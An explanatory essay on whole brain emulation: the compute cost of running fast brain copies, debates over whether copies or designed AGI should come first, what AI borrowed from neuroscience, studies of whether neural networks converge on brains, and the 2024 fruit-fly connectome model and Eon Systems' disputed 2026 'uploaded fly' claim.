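Suppose someone runs copies of a thousand varied experts, each at 1,000 times normal speed. Together they do a million years of thinking in a year. Genewein and colleagues' standard for an ASI is tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, which comes to a few hundred thousand years of work, so the copies would do enough thinking to meet it. They might still fail on a problem that needed long experiments, because they would have only one year to run them instead of ten.

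Both the speed and the number of copies multiply Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for one copy in real time:

- **Spiking neurons:** 10¹⁸ × 1,000 × 1,000 = 10²⁴ FLOP/s
- **Electrophysiology:** 10²² × 1,000 × 1,000 = 10²⁸ FLOP/s

For comparison, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s. The total was growing about threefold a year, which implies roughly 48 million by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) bases this equivalence on peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for an H100. On that generous measure, the world's AI chips can do about 10²³ operations a second.

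| What someone runs | Spiking neurons: share of world AI capacity | Electrophysiology: share of world AI capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One copy in real time | 0.001% | 10% |
| One copy at 1,000 times normal speed | 1% | 100 times the total |
| A thousand copies in real time | 1% | 100 times the total |
| A thousand copies at 1,000 times normal speed | 10 times the total | 100,000 times the total |

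If capacity kept tripling, it would reach 10²⁴ in about two years and 10²⁸ in about ten and a half. Epoch AI gives good reasons to doubt that growth can last that long. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching a trillion dollars a year, almost 1% of the world's output.

The table also understates the hardware the copies would need. A brain model may need 32-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does about thirty times more slowly. In that case, the thousand fast spiking copies would need about 300 times the world's computing capacity. Memory is also a limit, since by Sandberg and Bostrom's figures a thousand spiking copies need 8 million terabytes, while 48 million H100s hold about 3.8 million.

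One copy at 1,000 times normal speed needs only a thousandth of that memory, but its chips have to exchange signals much faster. If the model updates every millisecond of brain time, each update must finish within a microsecond, about the time a message takes to travel from one chip to another and back. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on whether brain copies could make AI safer, assumes the model updates ten times as often and concludes that a copy spread over 20,000 H100s could run at no more than about five times normal speed.

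That limit applies to today's chips and networks. Spikes take several milliseconds to cross a real brain, so distant chips might not need to communicate at every step. Special hardware could also pack more of the model close together. Bostrom's million-fold speed would be much harder to reach, because each millisecond of brain time would last a nanosecond, in which light travels 30 centimetres.

Hanson's economy also depends on the cost of running a copy. The memo's copy uses 20,000 chips, which at $2 an hour each cost $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. Epoch AI reports that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, a copy would match the professional's price in about 20 years, or 14 if it runs at five times normal speed. The starting cost may be higher, because the memo's estimate of 3 to 5 million gigabytes for the copy's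 synapses would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

### Changing the copy

Only the third step, changing the copy itself, would lead directly to a quality superintelligence. Builders may need only component understanding to copy a brain, but without system understanding they couldn't tell which changes would make the copy more intelligent. The 2008 plan was meant to avoid this problem.

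One reply is that they could use trial and error. A programmer can save a copy, change it, test it and go back to the saved version if it gets worse, which nobody can do with a living brain. Evolution improved brains without understanding them and without saved versions to go back to. At 1,000 times normal speed, a test that lasts a month for the copy takes 44 minutes, so one machine could run about 12,000 of them in a year. Some changes would be easy to try, such as imitating a stimulant by adjusting how neurons respond to a particular chemical.

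Trial and error also has problems. A month's test would miss damage that took years to appear, and a change that raised test scores might also alter what the copy cared about. According to the memo, sleep loss, common drugs and small genetic differences already affect how people think and feel, and a large increase in intelligence would be a much bigger intervention. If copies are conscious, thousands of failed trials would also harm thousands of people.

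Enlarging the copy may be harder than it sounds. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees', which suggests that more of much the same tissue can make a brain much more capable. But that extra tissue starts growing before birth and takes shape as the child learns. An engineer who added a billion neurons to a finished adult brain would have to decide what to connect them to. Growing a larger brain from a copied newborn might work better, but it would require knowing the rules of brain development and giving the copy a whole childhood.

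Chalmers also considers it possible, though unlikely, that human brains are at a local maximum, where no small change would improve them much even though quite different designs could do better. This would be a greater problem for copies than for engineered AI, since a copy has to start from the human design. Eth likewise expects the brain's architecture to set a lower ceiling for copies than for AI designed from scratch.

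### Which would come first

All three steps assume that people will have a working copy before they have something better. But researchers will probably learn about the brain gradually, and they might learn enough to build a brain-like AI long before they can copy a particular person's brain.

Eth compares three routes to AGI: designing it from scratch, borrowing key features of the brain's architecture ("neuromorphic" AGI), and emulating one person's brain. He says the neuromorphic route needs more conceptual understanding of the brain, while emulation needs more understanding of its details. This is close to the distinction between system and component understanding.

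Eth agrees with Bostrom that neuromorphic AGI would be the most dangerous kind. It would be messier than a designed system, so it would be harder to give it the goals people want, and it would lack a copied person's compassion. In Eth's view, expected safety follows a J-shaped curve as designs become more like the brain. It falls at first as they become messier, then rises steeply near an exact copy, which Eth considers the safest.

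Bostrom leans towards designing AGI from scratch, because designed AGI will eventually be the most powerful kind. A world that gets copies first must therefore survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. Eth replies that the copies would make the second transition safer. People would want to copy those who were unusually able and ethical, and such copies could think about the problem much faster than anyone else. Psychologists already know something about screening human minds, and one bad copy could hardly take over a world with billions of equally intelligent people.

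The disagreement comes down to a simple inequality. Let d be the risk of catastrophe if people build designed AGI without help, c the risk from introducing copies, and h the risk from designed AGI if copies help to build it. Getting copies first is safer if:

c + (1 − c) × h < d

If, purely for illustration, d is 20% and c is 5%, h must be below about 16%. That seems achievable for thousands of fast, careful researchers. But an attempt to get copies first could produce neuromorphic AGI instead. Suppose h is 10%, which makes the total risk with copies 14.5%. If the attempt has an even chance of producing neuromorphic AGI, with a risk of 30%, the overall risk is about 22%, which is higher than the 20% risk of not trying.

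To address this problem, Eth proposes developing tiny probes that can record inside a living brain. He thinks they should help emulation more than neuromorphic AGI, because emulation probably needs them and neuromorphic AGI may not. He concedes that the economy Hanson describes could undo part of the benefit, because employers would choose copies for profit rather than ethics, and stronger competition could tempt firms to neglect safety.

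### The case against emulation research

The forum post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* takes the danger of partial success much further. It accepts that a true copy of a human could be very good for humanity, but argues that researchers must first reproduce many smaller parts of what makes brains intelligent, and that AI companies would take and use those parts. On this view, solving nearly all of the problem would be excellent, but solving between 5% and 95% of it would be bad, and a project is far more likely to end up in that range.

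A secret project might avoid the leak, but the post doubts that such a large effort could stay secret for many years. It also doesn't expect a project to succeed by pure copying, without trying to understand anything. Teams would fill gaps in their measurements by training the model until it worked, and finding a part that works is easier than finding the one a human brain uses. The result could be a capable system that drifts further from human thought the longer it runs. A team could leave out the slow processes behind learning, which the post regards as the dangerous ones, but the copy might then be accurate for less than a minute and about as useful as a chatbot.

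This argument is convincing about the order in which results would appear, but less so about how much AI companies would gain. A half-finished model of a neuron is not a learning algorithm, and the difficulty of interpreting brains would slow the companies as well as emulation. The 2026 memo, which is also sceptical of emulation, estimates that spending $100 million on it would bring AGI forward by only about a day. A commenter on the post mostly agrees with it but expects mapping connectomes to do more good than harm. A map helps much more with copying what a particular brain has learned than with discovering how brains learn.

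### The hope for trusted copies

Supporters of emulation hope that fast copies of trusted people could solve the problems of controlling AI, or check the work of AI systems, when unaided people would be too slow. The copies would have to arrive in time. In *Digital people could make AI safer*, a contributor sees only a small chance that they will arrive before AGI, but suggests that the research could be useful earlier by improving connections between brains and computers. Anders Sandberg asked whether emulation would be "too little, too late" in the title of a talk listed in Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023). Schons expects the first human brain on a computer within a few decades but not within a few years.

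The memo concludes that copies will almost certainly be late. Its main assumptions are these:

- AGI arrives within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, while funding for emulation stays modest.
- Even with the help of superintelligent AI, a human copy then takes at least six months and more likely over a year. Tissue needs weeks of chemical preparation, and cautious teams would test the method on whole mouse brains first.
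- A copy remains expensive and runs at roughly human speed.
- Engineered AI keeps improving in the meantime, so copies never compete with it on ordinary intellectual work.

If these are right, copies matter mainly in a world that has paused AI development and is waiting for them. The memo works out what earlier research would be worth in that case. Suppose the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and copies take T months to build. Getting them Δ months sooner helps only if the pause would have collapsed in those last months, which has a probability of about:

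Δ × h × e^(−hT)

This is greatest when h = 1/T. If T is 12 months and $100 million of research now saves 0.3 months, the maximum is about 0.9%. The memo uses 0.3% as a more realistic figure, and assumes a 1% chance that the world both pauses AI and has a use for copies, and a ten-percentage-point cut in the risk of catastrophe if the copies arrive in time. Multiplying these gives a reduction in risk of three in a million.

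Most of these inputs are guesses, and the memo presents the model as deliberately simple. Its conclusion about timing seems more reliable than its conclusion about cost. If engineers could train a smaller network to behave like the copy at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a thousandth of the roadmap's figure, the price might fall from $40,000 an hour to about $40, well below the professional's. According to the memo, this might work for a few seconds of behaviour at a time but probably would not preserve how a person's beliefs and memories develop over years. Anyone who wanted a trusted person's judgement would need the network to preserve that development.

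## What AI took from the brain and what it left out, 1943 to 2022

Engineered AI, the main alternative to a copied brain, is partly based on the brain. Its basic unit began as a simplified neuron, and two of its main methods draw heavily on animal experiments. Most of the rest came from mathematics and from what computer chips do well.

### The artificial neuron

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described the neuron as a kind of switch. At each time step, it counts the active inputs that excite it and fires if the count reaches a threshold, but a single active inhibiting input keeps it silent. With two exciting inputs, a threshold of two makes the neuron compute "A and B", and a threshold of one makes it compute "A or B". McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of these switches can carry out logic. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing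 next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, point out that John von Neumann also drew on the limited knowledge of the brain at the time when he designed the basic layout of the modern computer.

The 1943 neuron couldn't learn, because its connections were fixed. Later researchers gave each connection an adjustable strength, called a weight. The neuron in most of today's networks computes:

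y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are their weights, and b is a constant that makes the neuron easier or harder to activate. A common choice for f leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the inputs are 1, 0.5 and 2, the weights are 0.6, −0.4 and 0.3, and b is −0.5:

(0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 2) − 0.5 = 0.5

The neuron outputs 0.5. If the second input rises to 3, the sum falls to −0.5 and the output is zero. A network consists of layers of these neurons, each layer taking its inputs from the one before.

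This formula shares its weighted sum with the simple spiking model in the 2008 emulation plan. But it has no voltage that carries over from one moment to the next, so it takes no account of when signals arrive. The other differences are also large:

| | Artificial neuron | Living neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | One number for each set of inputs | Usually spikes, whose timing can matter |
| Reliability | The same inputs give the same output | At some synapses, only one signal in ten gets across |
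| Effect on other neurons | Can excite some and inhibit others | Mostly excites all its targets or inhibits all of them |
| Chemistry | None | Neuromodulators change how it responds |
| Learning | Usually stops when training ends | Continues throughout life |
| Activity | Chips usually do the arithmetic even when the result is zero | A typical cortical neuron may fire less than once a second, and silence costs little energy |

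The figures for synapses and firing rates come from Zador and colleagues, who think sparse firing is one reason brains use so little energy. They report that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours. A 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, nearly 300 times less, though this leaves out the energy used in the brain's evolution.

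### Cats' eyes and monkeys' juice

Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the scene. Others responded to the same edge anywhere within a slightly larger area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network that alternated layers of units modelled on these two kinds of cell, and by the end of the decade Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a similar network to read handwritten digits.

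These networks rely on convolution, in which a small set of weights slides across an image. For example, if a row of pixels has brightness 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9, applying the weights −1 and +1 to each neighbouring pair gives 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, where the 9 marks the edge. Real networks learn their weights and often use three-by-three grids of them. Such a network applies the same nine weights across the whole image, whereas a neuron connected to every pixel of a 224-by-224 image would need 50,176 weights.

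Brains can't slide one set of synapses across a scene, so each patch of cortex needs its own cells. Engineers copied the arrangement of the detectors from biology but reused one set of weights across the whole image, which left fewer weights to learn. A convolutional network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, about fifty years after the biological discoveries behind it.

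Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has its roots in animal psychology. Edward Thorndike reported in 1898 that animals tend to repeat actions that have paid off. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn when a reward differs from what they expected. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed this idea into algorithms in the 1980s. One of them calculates a prediction error:

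δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V is the amount of future reward the program predicts, r is the reward it has just received, and γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The program adds a small fraction of the error to V(now). Suppose a light comes on before a drink of juice worth 1, and the program has learned to predict 0.6. When the juice arrives and the program predicts no further reward, the error is 0.4. If the program corrects a tenth of the error each time, its prediction rises to 0.64. Once it predicts 1, the juice causes no error, but if the juice doesn't come, the error is −1.

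Wolfram Schultz found much the same pattern in monkeys' dopamine neurons. The neurons fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly, didn't react to juice that a signal had predicted, and went quiet when predicted juice failed to come. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published this interpretation in 1997. Zador and colleagues cite the 1997 paper among the inspirations for reinforcement learning, but AI researchers had already developed the algorithm with help from psychologists, and its mathematics then helped to explain the neurons.

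### What came from elsewhere

Nearly all modern networks learn by backpropagation, which comes from calculus. Suppose the neuron in the first example should have output 1 instead of 0.5. Calculus gives the amount by which a small change in each weight would reduce the squared error, which here is proportional to that weight's input. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.65, −0.375 and 0.4, b becomes −0.45, and the output rises to about 0.81. In a network with many layers, the program works backwards from the final error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it.

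It is hard to see how a brain could do backpropagation exactly. Synapses mostly carry signals one way, and a neuron would need information about the strengths of synapses further along the chain. One objection Kokotajlo collects is that brains seem to do something closer to Hebbian learning, in which a synapse grows stronger when the neurons on both sides are active together. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether brains can approximate backpropagation.

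The transformer, the design behind large language models, dates from 2017. It represents each word as a list of numbers and updates that list using information from other words, an operation called attention. It scores how relevant each of the other words is and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 67%, 24% and 9%. It then combines information from the words in those proportions.

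Zador and colleagues write that attention in the brain "loosely inspired" transformers. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, describe transformers as designed for graphics chips, which do many calculations at the same time. Both accounts may be right, but the chips explain more of the design. Earlier language networks read one word after another and carried a running memory forward, much as a listener has to. The transformer, the most successful design in AI, moved away from the brain on this point, because it can compare all the words in a training passage at once.

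### Sutton and the NeuroAI programme

Richard Sutton, who helped turn animal learning into algorithms, also wrote the best-known case against building human knowledge into AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that general methods that use more computing power work best in the end, "and by a large margin", because computing keeps getting cheaper. The two methods he means are search and learning.

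His evidence comes from four fields. In 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play did the same in Go. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, networks that learned their own features replaced methods that used hand-designed features, and these networks kept little built-in structure apart from convolution.

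Sutton predicts that this will keep happening. He expects built-in knowledge to help at first, then stop helping and hold back progress, and the breakthroughs to come from scaling up search and learning. He gives no dates and doesn't say how much computing power a human-level system would need.

Sutton's essay warns against building in "how we think we think", which is closer to introspection than to recordings from neurons, so it is not the verdict on neuroscience that people often take it to be. He wants programs that can discover things as people do, rather than ones with human discoveries built in. A researcher who found the brain's learning rule and ran it on a large computer would be following his advice. His argument applies much more strongly to programming in the contents of an adult mind, which he calls irredeemably complex.

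Zador and 26 co-authors, including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, first circulated their paper in 2022. They predict that a better understanding of how brains compute will reveal basic ingredients of intelligence and set off the next revolution in AI. They think it "quite likely" that AI needs new inspiration from nature, and say a growing number of researchers doubt that scaling up current methods will be enough.

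They also predict that a machine with an animal's skills would be most of the way to human intelligence. They reason that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought appeared very recently. They propose an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial beaver would pass if its behaviour, including dam-building, were indistinguishable from a real beaver's. Researchers would start with worms and flies and work up to rodents and primates.

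Zador and colleagues respond to the aeroplane reply by pointing out that aeronautical engineers aren't trying to match birds, whereas many AI researchers are trying to match people. That is a good reason to keep studying biology, but it doesn't show that a machine must learn from biology to get an animal's abilities.

So far, AI has not developed in the expected order. Language models have become far better at reasoning since 2022 without first mastering what a beaver can do. This doesn't refute the broader claim that neuroscience could help, but Zador and colleagues concede that when AI does draw on neuroscience, the findings are often decades old. They blame a shortage of people trained in both fields. Another possibility is that the simple, useful ideas came early, and what biologists have learned since is harder to use. Researchers are still looking for ideas that AI can use. *Artificial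 intelligence meets brain theory (again)* lists talks from a workshop that the US National Institutes of Health held in November 2024, including one on computing with astrocytes, a type of glial cell, and one on adding dendrites to AI systems.

### Kokotajlo's test for a missing ingredient

Kokotajlo's argument about the brain's complexity also applies to the table of differences between artificial and living neurons, and suggests that those differences don't mean AI must fail. Even if a simple network ten times the size of his brain were enough for AI to succeed, he writes, "my brain would still look the way it does", because evolution favours compact, intricate designs.

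He adds that much of the brain's intricacy may have nothing to do with ability. A brilliant animal with no built-in drives might never reproduce, and its genes would disappear. Evolution therefore had to add instincts that direct intelligence towards survival and offspring. The cells that release a nursing mother's milk, for example, are complicated, but a scientist doesn't need them to think.

A friend of Kokotajlo's objected that artificial networks lack glia, Hebbian learning and the ability to recover from damage. Kokotajlo matches each point with an objection someone in the late 1800s could have made to flying machines, which didn't flap, had no feathers for air to seep through and couldn't regrow damaged parts. Those objections would have been accurate, but none of the missing features turned out to be necessary for flight.

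To pass his test, doubters must therefore show that powerful AI needs the missing property, and that engineers are unlikely to get it soon after their networks are big enough and have trained for long enough. The second condition is hard to meet because engineers can search for a design by computer, borrow from biology, think of something new, or use brute force to make the problem easier. To illustrate brute force, Kokotajlo imagines engines a hundred times as powerful for their weight as those of the Wrights' day. Leonardo's flapping machine still wouldn't fly with one, but a crude frame with a rotor at each end would, so inventors would need far less insight to find something that worked. He expects larger networks and longer training to help AI researchers in the same way.

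For learning from little data, his main test case, he sketches the best argument he can for the other side. On the first condition, it relies on jobs that offer little practice, where a slow learner would make costly mistakes or fall behind as the world changed. On the second condition, the argument has four steps:

1. Researchers have tried for decades to make machines learn as efficiently as people, without success.
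2. Larger networks do need fewer examples, but if the trend continues, networks even a few orders of magnitude larger will still fall short of people.
3. A computer search for a better learning method would probably take too long, judging by how long evolution took.
4. Efficient learning doesn't seem to need a network as big as a brain, so the failure to achieve it in small networks suggests that large ones won't solve the problem soon either.

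Kokotajlo says he made up these claims as ones that would persuade him if true, and he thinks some are false.

Language models train on far more words than a person hears. The research group EleutherAI trained its Pythia language models on about 300 billion tokens, or word fragments, equal to perhaps 225 billion words. Someone who hears 30,000 words a day for twenty years hears about 220 million, roughly a thousand times fewer. But a system that needs an enormous amount of data to learn language and general knowledge can then learn a new task from a handful of examples. People also inherit a great deal from evolution that they don't have to learn. The first condition therefore holds only if an AI must learn quickly from scratch, or if fast learning of new tasks doesn't carry over to jobs that take months to master.

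Slow learning could also delay AGI, even if the finished system never had to learn quickly, because a method that needs more examples needs more computing to train. Kokotajlo's version leaves this out.

The test is a fair demand of doubters, but it doesn't show that the optimist is right. Kokotajlo assumes that size and training time matter most, as power and weight did for aircraft engines, and admits that he hasn't argued for this.

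### Do stronger networks become more like brains?

Training can produce brain-like features that nobody designed. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives the example of vision networks, whose early layers learn to detect edges at particular angles, much like cells in the first visual area of the cortex. This raises the question of whether networks become even more like brains as they improve.

Researchers usually test this by showing the same pictures to a network and to a person or monkey. They fit a linear formula that predicts each brain response from the activity in one layer of the network, then test the formula on new pictures. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses. Since brain recordings are noisy, many teams divide the score by the highest score any model could achieve. A correlation of 0.4 where the limit is 0.8 then counts as 0.5.

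Recent studies seem to contradict each other on whether stronger or larger networks are more brain-like. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) found that they are. Linsley and colleagues found that this was true only up to a point, and *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) found the reverse. The broadest comparison of vision networks, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), found that the similarity levels off. Two studies of language models found the same: *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) and *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain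 encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Networks | Brain data | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shen and colleagues | 594 vision, 36 language | People viewing pictures | Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | Better networks are more similar: r = 0.53 for vision, 0.89 for language |
| Raugel and colleagues | 8 versions of one vision design | People viewing pictures | Linear prediction | Score rises with size, from 0.096 to 0.107 |
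| Gokce and colleagues | Over 600 vision | Monkeys and people | Linear prediction | Rises with training, then levels off |
| Linsley and colleagues | Hundreds of vision | Monkeys | Linear prediction | Rises until about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photograph test, then falls |
| Qian and colleagues | 43 vision | Two monkeys | Decision variable correlation | Falls as ImageNet accuracy rises: r = −0.70 |
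| AlKhamissi and colleagues | 8 language | People reading or listening | Linear prediction | Peaks after about 8 billion of 300 billion training tokens, then stays roughly level |
| Oota and colleagues | Language, 1 to 14 billion weights | Nine people listening to stories | Linear prediction | 3 billion weights do as well as 14 billion; the smallest do worse |

Comparing the sizes of the effects resolves some of the conflict. Raugel and colleagues' score rose by only about 11% while the networks grew fiftyfold, which is hard to distinguish from levelling off. The largest gains were in regions far from the first stages of vision, so a whole-brain average may hide some of the change.

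The measures also capture different things. CKA compares two tables, one showing how similarly the network responds to each pair of inputs and the other showing the same for the brain. AlKhamissi and colleagues rejected it for their language data because it gave random strings of tokens about the same score as real sentences. Shen and colleagues used different recordings, so this doesn't overturn their result. But their language models processed captions while the people looked at the pictures, so their figure of 0.89 is little evidence of how brains handle language.

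Decision variable correlation compares only the activity in the network and the brain that helps to tell one category from another. For each pair of categories, such as cars and boats, Qian and colleagues measured how strongly each image pushed the network's activity, and the monkey's, towards one answer. They then checked whether the same images were hard for both to classify. The correlation was 0.57 between the two monkeys, but averaged only 0.29 between networks and monkeys. A network can therefore contain much of the information found in a visual cortex and still use it differently.

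Linsley and colleagues asked people to mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise an object, and compared these with the parts that affected the networks' answers. The most accurate networks relied more on backgrounds, textures and printed labels. When the team trained networks to use the parts that people had marked, they matched monkey neurons more closely. The divergence therefore seems to come from what the networks learned to do, not from a basic limit on artificial neurons.

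Architecture matters less than might be expected. In Gokce and colleagues' comparison, CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual cortex, scored well after very little training, but transformers could overtake it when trained on enough pictures. Adding brain recordings to one transformer's training raised its brain-similarity score from 0.529 to 0.535, but its object-recognition accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) found that language models trained to match brains *less* well did worse on language tasks. Brains and networks may need some of the same information, but beyond that, making a network more brain-like doesn't necessarily make it better.

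When language models' match to the brain levels off, the reason may have more to do with the brain regions compared than with the models. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared their models with the brain's language network, which people can lose to injury and still reason and do mathematics. The match improved as the models learned grammar, then levelled off while their reasoning kept improving. As their reasoning improved, the models might have come to match activity elsewhere in the brain, but the study did not set out to test this.

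High scores can also mislead. Larger models represent each word with more numbers, which gives the linear formula more inputs to predict from. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study in which correcting for this shrank or even reversed the advantage of larger models. When Oota and colleagues compressed their models, the models became worse at grammar, but their match to the brain hardly changed. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that models predicted brain activity in Mandarin, English and French speakers, but concluded that this reveals less about shared mechanisms than researchers had assumed. The models may match the brain simply because both represent what words mean.

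*Contravariance Theory* offers a reason for the similarity between vision networks and the brain. An easy task has many possible solutions, so two systems that learn it separately may reach very different ones. A hard task has fewer, so they are more likely to reach similar ones. Similarity to the brain falls among the most accurate vision networks. This would seem to count against the idea if scoring higher on ImageNet were the same task that monkeys' eyes and brains evolved to do, but the networks' use of backgrounds and labels suggests that it is a different one.

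*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) compares the partial convergence of language models and brains to the wings of bats and birds, which evolved separately. If the comparison is right, engineers may arrive at some of the brain's solutions without looking for them, just as the demands of flight would have led them to something like a wing even if nobody had ever seen a bird.

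## Copies of small brains, 2024 to 2026

The fruit fly's brain is the largest mapped completely, synapse by synapse. The map, called FlyWire, shows about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and took about five years to make. In 2024 researchers turned it into a running model using very little theory of what the fly's circuits do, so the model is the best test so far of the idea behind the 2008 plan.

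### A fly brain built from its map

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, gave every neuron the same simple rule, close to the leaky counter in the 2008 plan. A neuron's voltage v rests at V₀, which is −52 millivolts, and the neuron fires when v reaches −45. In between, the voltage follows:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

T is 20 milliseconds and sets how slowly the voltage drifts back to rest. The input from other neurons, g, fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. Whenever neuron j fires, it changes g in each neuron it connects to by:

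w = ±0.275 millivolts × the number of synapses from j

The sign is plus if j excites other neurons and minus if it inhibits them. The team determined this from software predictions of the transmitter each neuron releases. They were free to choose only the 0.275, and the other numbers came from earlier work on flies. With these values, one spike through one synapse raises a resting neuron's voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, so a neuron needs input through about 160 synapses at once to fire.

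The model has 127,400 neurons, about 92% of those in the map, which just passes the 90% threshold that Zanichelli and colleagues set for a "whole brain" model. None fires until an experimenter stimulates some of them. Shiu and colleagues began with the taste neurons that detect sugar. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. When the team made the model's sugar neurons on one side fire, MN9 fired too, more strongly on the opposite side. This fits the behaviour of real flies, which bend the proboscis towards the food.

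The team also randomly shuffled the connection strengths, keeping the same overall mix of strong and weak ones. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real map, but in one run out of 100 with shuffled strengths. The response therefore depended on the fly's particular wiring and not just on the size of the network.

The weakest sugar signal activated 45 neurons in the model brain and the strongest activated 455, which is less than 0.4% of the total.

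### What the 91% measures

Shiu and colleagues compared the model's predictions with living flies, partly by using earlier results and partly by switching neurons on or off with light. These are some of the main tests:

| Test | Prediction | Living flies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten cell types that respond to sugar and trigger feeding | All ten respond; eight activate MN9 | All ten do both |
| Switching on 106 cell types, one type at a time | 11 lift the proboscis; 95 don't | 10 of the 11 did; so did 4 of the 95 |
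| Silencing six cell types that the model needs for its response to water | All six silencings reduce the response | Five did |
| Switching on Ir94e taste neurons, which earlier work had linked to attraction | They suppress feeding on weak sugar but not on strong sugar | Both parts were right |
| Stimulating two groups of touch neurons in the antennae, both wired to the same grooming neuron | Only one group activates it strongly | Right |

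The team could test 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% of those agreed with experiment. That figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because most of the 106 cell types in the second test have no effect on the proboscis. Predicting "no effect" for all 106 would have been right 87% of the time, compared with 95% for the model. Excluding the second test, the model's accuracy is 84%.

This is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and the Ir94e result was new to biologists. But the predictions concern taste and grooming, which the team chose because biologists already knew which neurons carry signals in and out. So neither percentage measures how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces.

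The model's failures also point to what it leaves out. In living flies, a cell type called Phantom triggers feeding, although it inhibits other neurons. Shiu and colleagues suspect that it silences a second neuron that normally inhibits a third. In the model, the second neuron isn't firing to begin with, so silencing it changes nothing. Another cell type, Usnea, is necessary for feeding in living flies but not in the model. The team guessed that it works through neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the model doesn't include. Cells need a certain gene to process neuropeptides, and when the team disabled it only in Usnea, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

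### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering, and colleagues had reported the same figure, but as a score for predictions about individual circuits. Their study did not include a virtual body or test walking.

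Eon joined the 2024 brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing model of a fly's body that runs in a physics simulator. The simulated body sends signals to the brain model's sensory neurons, and activity in the brain model selects what the body does. In a real fly, the brain sends commands to the nerve cord, the counterpart of our spinal cord, and motor neurons in the nerve cord move the legs. FlyWire does not include the nerve cord. Andregg acknowledges that Eon couldn't trace those motor neurons and instead used what biologists know about the brain's activity when a fly wants to move in a certain way.

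The main objection, from a group that wants brain emulation to succeed, concerns that gap. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) argues that the walking and grooming are routines in the body model, which the connectome only switches on. A body model with built-in balancing and stepping can turn almost any signal into fly-like movement. The environment was also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible action at each moment. The glowing brain activity in the video came from a second model, of the fly's visual system, which other researchers had trained on a task and which played no part in steering the body.

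The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes an experiment in which the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues tested this objection. They connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body, then used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked, and since a worm has no legs, the walking must have come from the trained network and the body.

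According to The Transmitter, Eon also used reinforcement learning, although The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* had contrasted its method with projects that relied on such techniques instead of brain data. The Carboncopies Foundation describes the routines as hard-coded. On either account, the connectome did not generate the steps. Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that a random network might make the same body walk, and that Eon had not published enough to check whether its connectome did better. Shiu agreed that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

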